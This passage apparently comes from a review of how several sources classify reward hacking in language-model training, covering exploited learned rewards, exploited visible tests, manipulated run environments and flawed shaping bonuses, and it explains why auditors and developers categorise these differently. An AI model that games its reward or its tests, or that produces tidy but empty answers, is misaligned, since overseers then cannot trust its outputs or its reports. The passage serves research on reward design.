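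*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also has four categories: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the environment in which a program runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It warns against combining them into a single rate. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) attributes reward hacking in general to the difficulty of writing a reward that fully captures the true objective. *AI Finds A Way* separates agents that game the training signal from those that break the intended limits of their environment, and notes that its categories overlap. Under that scheme, a harmful bonus would count as a flawed training signal, like every other faulty reward.

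Sources on reward design are more likely to mention bonuses separately. In 2020, DeepMind named badly designed shaping as one source of faulty rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) discusses shaping and reward hacking under separate headings but calls them "fundamentally coupled", because each added component gives the model something new to exploit. It recommends developing shaping and protection against hacking together.

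These classifications probably differ because they serve different people. An auditor who sees a model produce tidy but empty answers can call this a formatting exploit without knowing how the reward was built, but the developer who has to fix it needs to know. The developer can delete a format bonus or change when it applies, but if the cause is a learned judge that prefers tidy answers, there is no separate term to delete.
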